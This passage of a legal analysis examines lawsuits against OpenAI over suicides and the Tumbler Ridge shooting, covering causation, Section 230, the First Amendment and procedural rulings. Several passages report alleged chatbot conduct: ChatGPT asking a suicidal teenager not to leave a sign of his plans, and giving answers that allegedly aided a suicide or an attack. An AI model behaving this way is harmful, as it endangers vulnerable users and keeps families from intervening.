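Adam's parents can argue causation from a single exchange, such as the one in which ChatGPT asked him not to leave a sign of his plans. They don't have to prove what his life would have been like if ChatGPT had never existed. If they can show that he would otherwise have left the sign, that they would have seen it, and that they would then have kept him safe, the exchange was probably an actual cause of his death. They could make a similar argument about the answers he received in his last hours. Either argument is easier for a jury to assess than one about the combined effect of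 seven months of conversation.

The evidence on foreseeability favours the family. Adam had told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts, and if OpenAI's system flagged his messages at the time, the company can't easily call his death unforeseeable. The rule in *Tate* is a greater problem for the family. Months of planning are hard to reconcile with an uncontrollable impulse, and OpenAI's published instructions for the model to encourage users to seek help are evidence against an intention to cause distress. The Raines may do best to argue that *Tate* shouldn't apply to a product that allegedly helped with the suicide itself.

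The San Francisco Focal reports that, according to the Habib lawsuit, Mathias began expressing suicidal thoughts in late March 2026, after ChatGPT had introduced existential ideas. He died in April. If he really had no earlier symptoms, there are fewer competing explanations than in Adam's case. But a few conversations are a less obvious cause of such a rapid change than months of daily use, and a 15-year-old may hide distress from his family.

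### Causation in Tumbler Ridge

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs blame OpenAI both for what ChatGPT wrote and for not calling the police, and they need separate evidence for each claim.

A claim about the police depends on a chain of events that never happened. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there was an 80% chance that the police would have investigated a report seriously, a 70% chance that they would then have removed the guns or got Van Rootselaar treatment, and a 70% chance that this would have prevented an attack eight months later:

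0.80 × 0.70 × 0.70 ≈ 39%

Each step is likely, but the chance of the whole chain is below the 50% that the plaintiffs have to exceed. If each step had a 90% chance, the whole chain would have a chance of about 73%. Evidence about the local police could therefore decide the issue. Canadian police can ask a judge for a warrant to seize guns when there are reasonable grounds to think that leaving them with someone is dangerous. Records of how often the local police did this after similar reports, and of what they already knew about this household, would be much more useful than how confident anyone feels in hindsight.

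Plaintiffs suing over ChatGPT's answers must prove that those answers strengthened the attacker's intention or made the attack deadlier. If the answers only made it deadlier, ChatGPT might have been a cause of some injuries but not others, so plaintiffs who were in the same building could get different results. The alleged involvement of the woman charged with conspiracy does not automatically relieve OpenAI of responsibility, because an injury can have several causes.

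Because reviewers banned Van Rootselaar over gun violence, OpenAI can't easily argue that a shooting was a wholly unforeseeable kind of harm, though it can argue that this particular shooting wasn't foreseeable eight months ahead.

Even if a jury found OpenAI liable, it would probably put most of the blame on the attacker. Under California's negligence rules, a defendant may have to pay all of a victim's economic losses, such as medical bills, but only its own share of damages for pain and grief. If a jury awarded $5 million for economic losses and $10 million for pain and grief, and found OpenAI 20% responsible, the company could owe the full $5 million plus $2 million of the $10 million.

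### Section 230

Section 230, a US statute, shields online services from liability for content supplied by others, so a person defamed in a Facebook post usually has to sue whoever wrote it. The protection doesn't cover content that a company helped to create, even "in part."

This protection is a poor fit for ChatGPT's answers. Nobody else wrote the sentence asking Adam not to leave a sign of his plans. OpenAI trained the model and its computers produced the words, so it is hard to see who the other author would be. OpenAI could argue that the model draws on other people's writing and responds to a user's prompt, but that argument might be stronger if ChatGPT had only displayed a passage from someone's website.

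The claim about failing to report Van Rootselaar does involve another person's content, because she wrote the threats. But a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, helps the plaintiffs. Two men had used a modelling website to find women whom they then drugged and raped, and a victim said the site's owner had known about them. The court ruled that Section 230 did not bar her claim that the owner should have warned users, since it could have done so without removing any post. The court didn't decide whether the owner had a duty to warn them. Section 230 therefore seems a weaker defence for OpenAI than the ordinary rule about strangers.

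### The First Amendment

The First Amendment protects much dangerous speech. Under a test from 1969, the government generally can't punish someone for advocating violence unless the speech is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. The amendment can also limit private lawsuits. In 1988, a California court threw out a suit by parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide.

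Osbourne sang the same words to everyone and did not know that this listener was in danger, whereas ChatGPT was replying to one boy who had described his suicide attempts. The case of Michelle Carter, a Massachusetts teenager who urged her boyfriend to kill himself, may be a closer comparison. In 2019 the state's highest court upheld her manslaughter conviction and rejected her free speech defence. However, Carter knew what she was asking him to do, and a language model has no obvious equivalent of her intent.

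The defence also depends on whether ChatGPT's output is speech, and whose speech it is. Even if the model has no rights, users have a right to receive information. If a judge allowed liability for any upsetting answer, companies could stop their chatbots from discussing suicide, war and crime altogether. This concern is much weaker for personalised help with a suicide or an attack, and weaker still for the claim about the police, which concerns how OpenAI handled a threat.

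### The terms of use

OpenAI's argument that Adam broke its terms of use may not help it much. In California, a victim's own fault usually reduces the damages without ending the case. A company is also expected to plan for foreseeable misuse, and it is highly foreseeable that a teenager would try to get around a refusal. Minors can also cancel most contracts, so any promise Adam made in the terms is less useful to OpenAI. The terms may matter more for adults such as Allan Brooks, who could agree to a binding contract.

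### What *Garcia* established

The most important earlier ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida suit over a 14-year-old who died after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of his mother's claims to proceed, including those for negligence, wrongful death and product liability, but dismissed a claim for intentionally causing emotional distress.

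Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI want California courts to make the same distinction. Conway also wrote that she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage," which left Character Technologies free to raise the First Amendment again with more evidence.

The ruling is narrower than a finding that chatbots have no free speech protection, which is how news reports sometimes describe it. The judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true, and she made no finding that the app caused the boy's death. She applied Florida law, and her decision doesn't bind a California court. It also didn't address Section 230, because the company hadn't relied on it at that point.

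After Judge Conway let the case proceed, the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, as did several other families. They did not disclose the terms. The settlement does not establish that the company was at fault or what a jury would have awarded, and it prevented an appeals court from reviewing Conway's reasoning.

### Rulings in the state cases against OpenAI

Judge Stephen Murphy's coordination order of 3 February 2026 also paused the twelve cases until a trial judge took over. During the pause, neither side could litigate whether the complaints were legally sufficient, according to the Superior Court of California. Murphy left out a thirteenth case, brought by Taylor Rose Knowlton, because he had no proof that the lawyers had given proper notice of it.

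There is no known ruling from Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees the cases, on OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service.

The Jane Doe stalking case produced a quicker result. OpenAI suspended the account of Doe's former partner on 8 April 2026, and she sued the next day. Judge Kahn of San Francisco ruled that the account must stay blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers the man's chat logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The ruling was emergency protection for someone who said she was in immediate danger, so it is little help in predicting whether she will win damages. But it shows that a victim can get another person's logs quickly when a judge thinks the danger is serious enough.

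The known rulings in the suits by US states are also about procedure. A federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court in September 2026. There is no known decision on Florida's request for a temporary order restricting new models.

### Rulings in the federal cases

In April 2026, Seeborg refused to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate in favor of a parallel state case. A federal court can defer to a state case in this way only in exceptional circumstances, and Seeborg doubted that the state case would resolve the whole dispute, the Daily Journal reported. OpenAI may therefore have to defend itself over the same conversations in two courts, which could reach different conclusions.

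In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI's first major request was to move the dispute to Canada. In dozens of motions filed in September 2026, it argued that British Columbia courts are "best suited" to decide questions about local police, schools, gun regulation and mental health care. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports that the company also cited the witnesses and records there.

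This is a serious argument, because much of the evidence about what the police would have done is in Canada, and US courts give less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court. But OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, and its staff decided whether to report Van Rootselaar.

The choice of country could greatly affect the damages, because Canada's Supreme Court has capped awards for pain and suffering since 1978. Adjusted for inflation, the cap is now more than C$400,000. If Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley grants OpenAI's request, the plaintiffs could normally sue again in British Columbia, so a dismissal on this ground would not mean their claims lacked merit.

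OpenAI has also asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police. The court is not known to have ruled on either request. The plaintiffs filed amended complaints on 8 December. An amended complaint normally replaces the earlier one, so OpenAI may have to renew some of its arguments.

When Corley unsealed most of the chat logs on 3 December, she called OpenAI's "blanket" request for secrecy "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already reported many of the conversations, according to The Canadian Press. She also refused the plaintiffs' request to black out possible sexual content involving a minor.

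The order could help other plaintiffs who want chat logs made public. But the court did not rule that the Stored Communications Act can never cover ChatGPT, so OpenAI can still make a better argument in another case.

### British Columbia's claim for its costs

British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in federal court in San Francisco in September 2026, alleging negligence and an unsafe design. The province wants compensation for past and future spending on the emergency response and the town's recovery. TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that these costs include mental health support and a replacement for the school, which is being demolished. The province also wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it detects and responds to threats of violence.

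OpenAI has asked to move the cases, saying that British Columbia's interest in the tragedy "far outweighs" California's. That request is more awkward because the province's government has itself chosen to sue in California.

British Columbia's claim faces difficulties that the families' claims don't. American courts often refuse to let governments recover the cost of ordinary public services, such as police and ambulances, unless a statute allows it. The province has a law for recovering health care costs from people who cause injuries, which could help it recover some of its costs if the court applies it. The cost of replacing the school is harder to recover because OpenAI can argue that replacing it was the province's decision, even though few people would want children to return to that building.

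British Columbia also says the shooting would not have happened if OpenAI had followed its reviewers' advice, so it must prove the same uncertain chain of events that the families must.

### Settlement talks and trial dates

British Columbia Premier David Eby says OpenAI left mediation before the survivors sued in September, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). Eby supports the plaintiffs, and his account doesn't include what either side offered. Leaving mediation is also weak evidence about the merits of the case, since a company may leave because it expects to win or because the other side wants too much.

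As of 8 December 2026, OpenAI is not known to have settled with any of these plaintiffs, and no trial date is known. In large coordinated proceedings, judges often try a few representative cases first. A verdict in one would give both sides a much better idea of what the remaining cases are worth, though it would not bind the other families.
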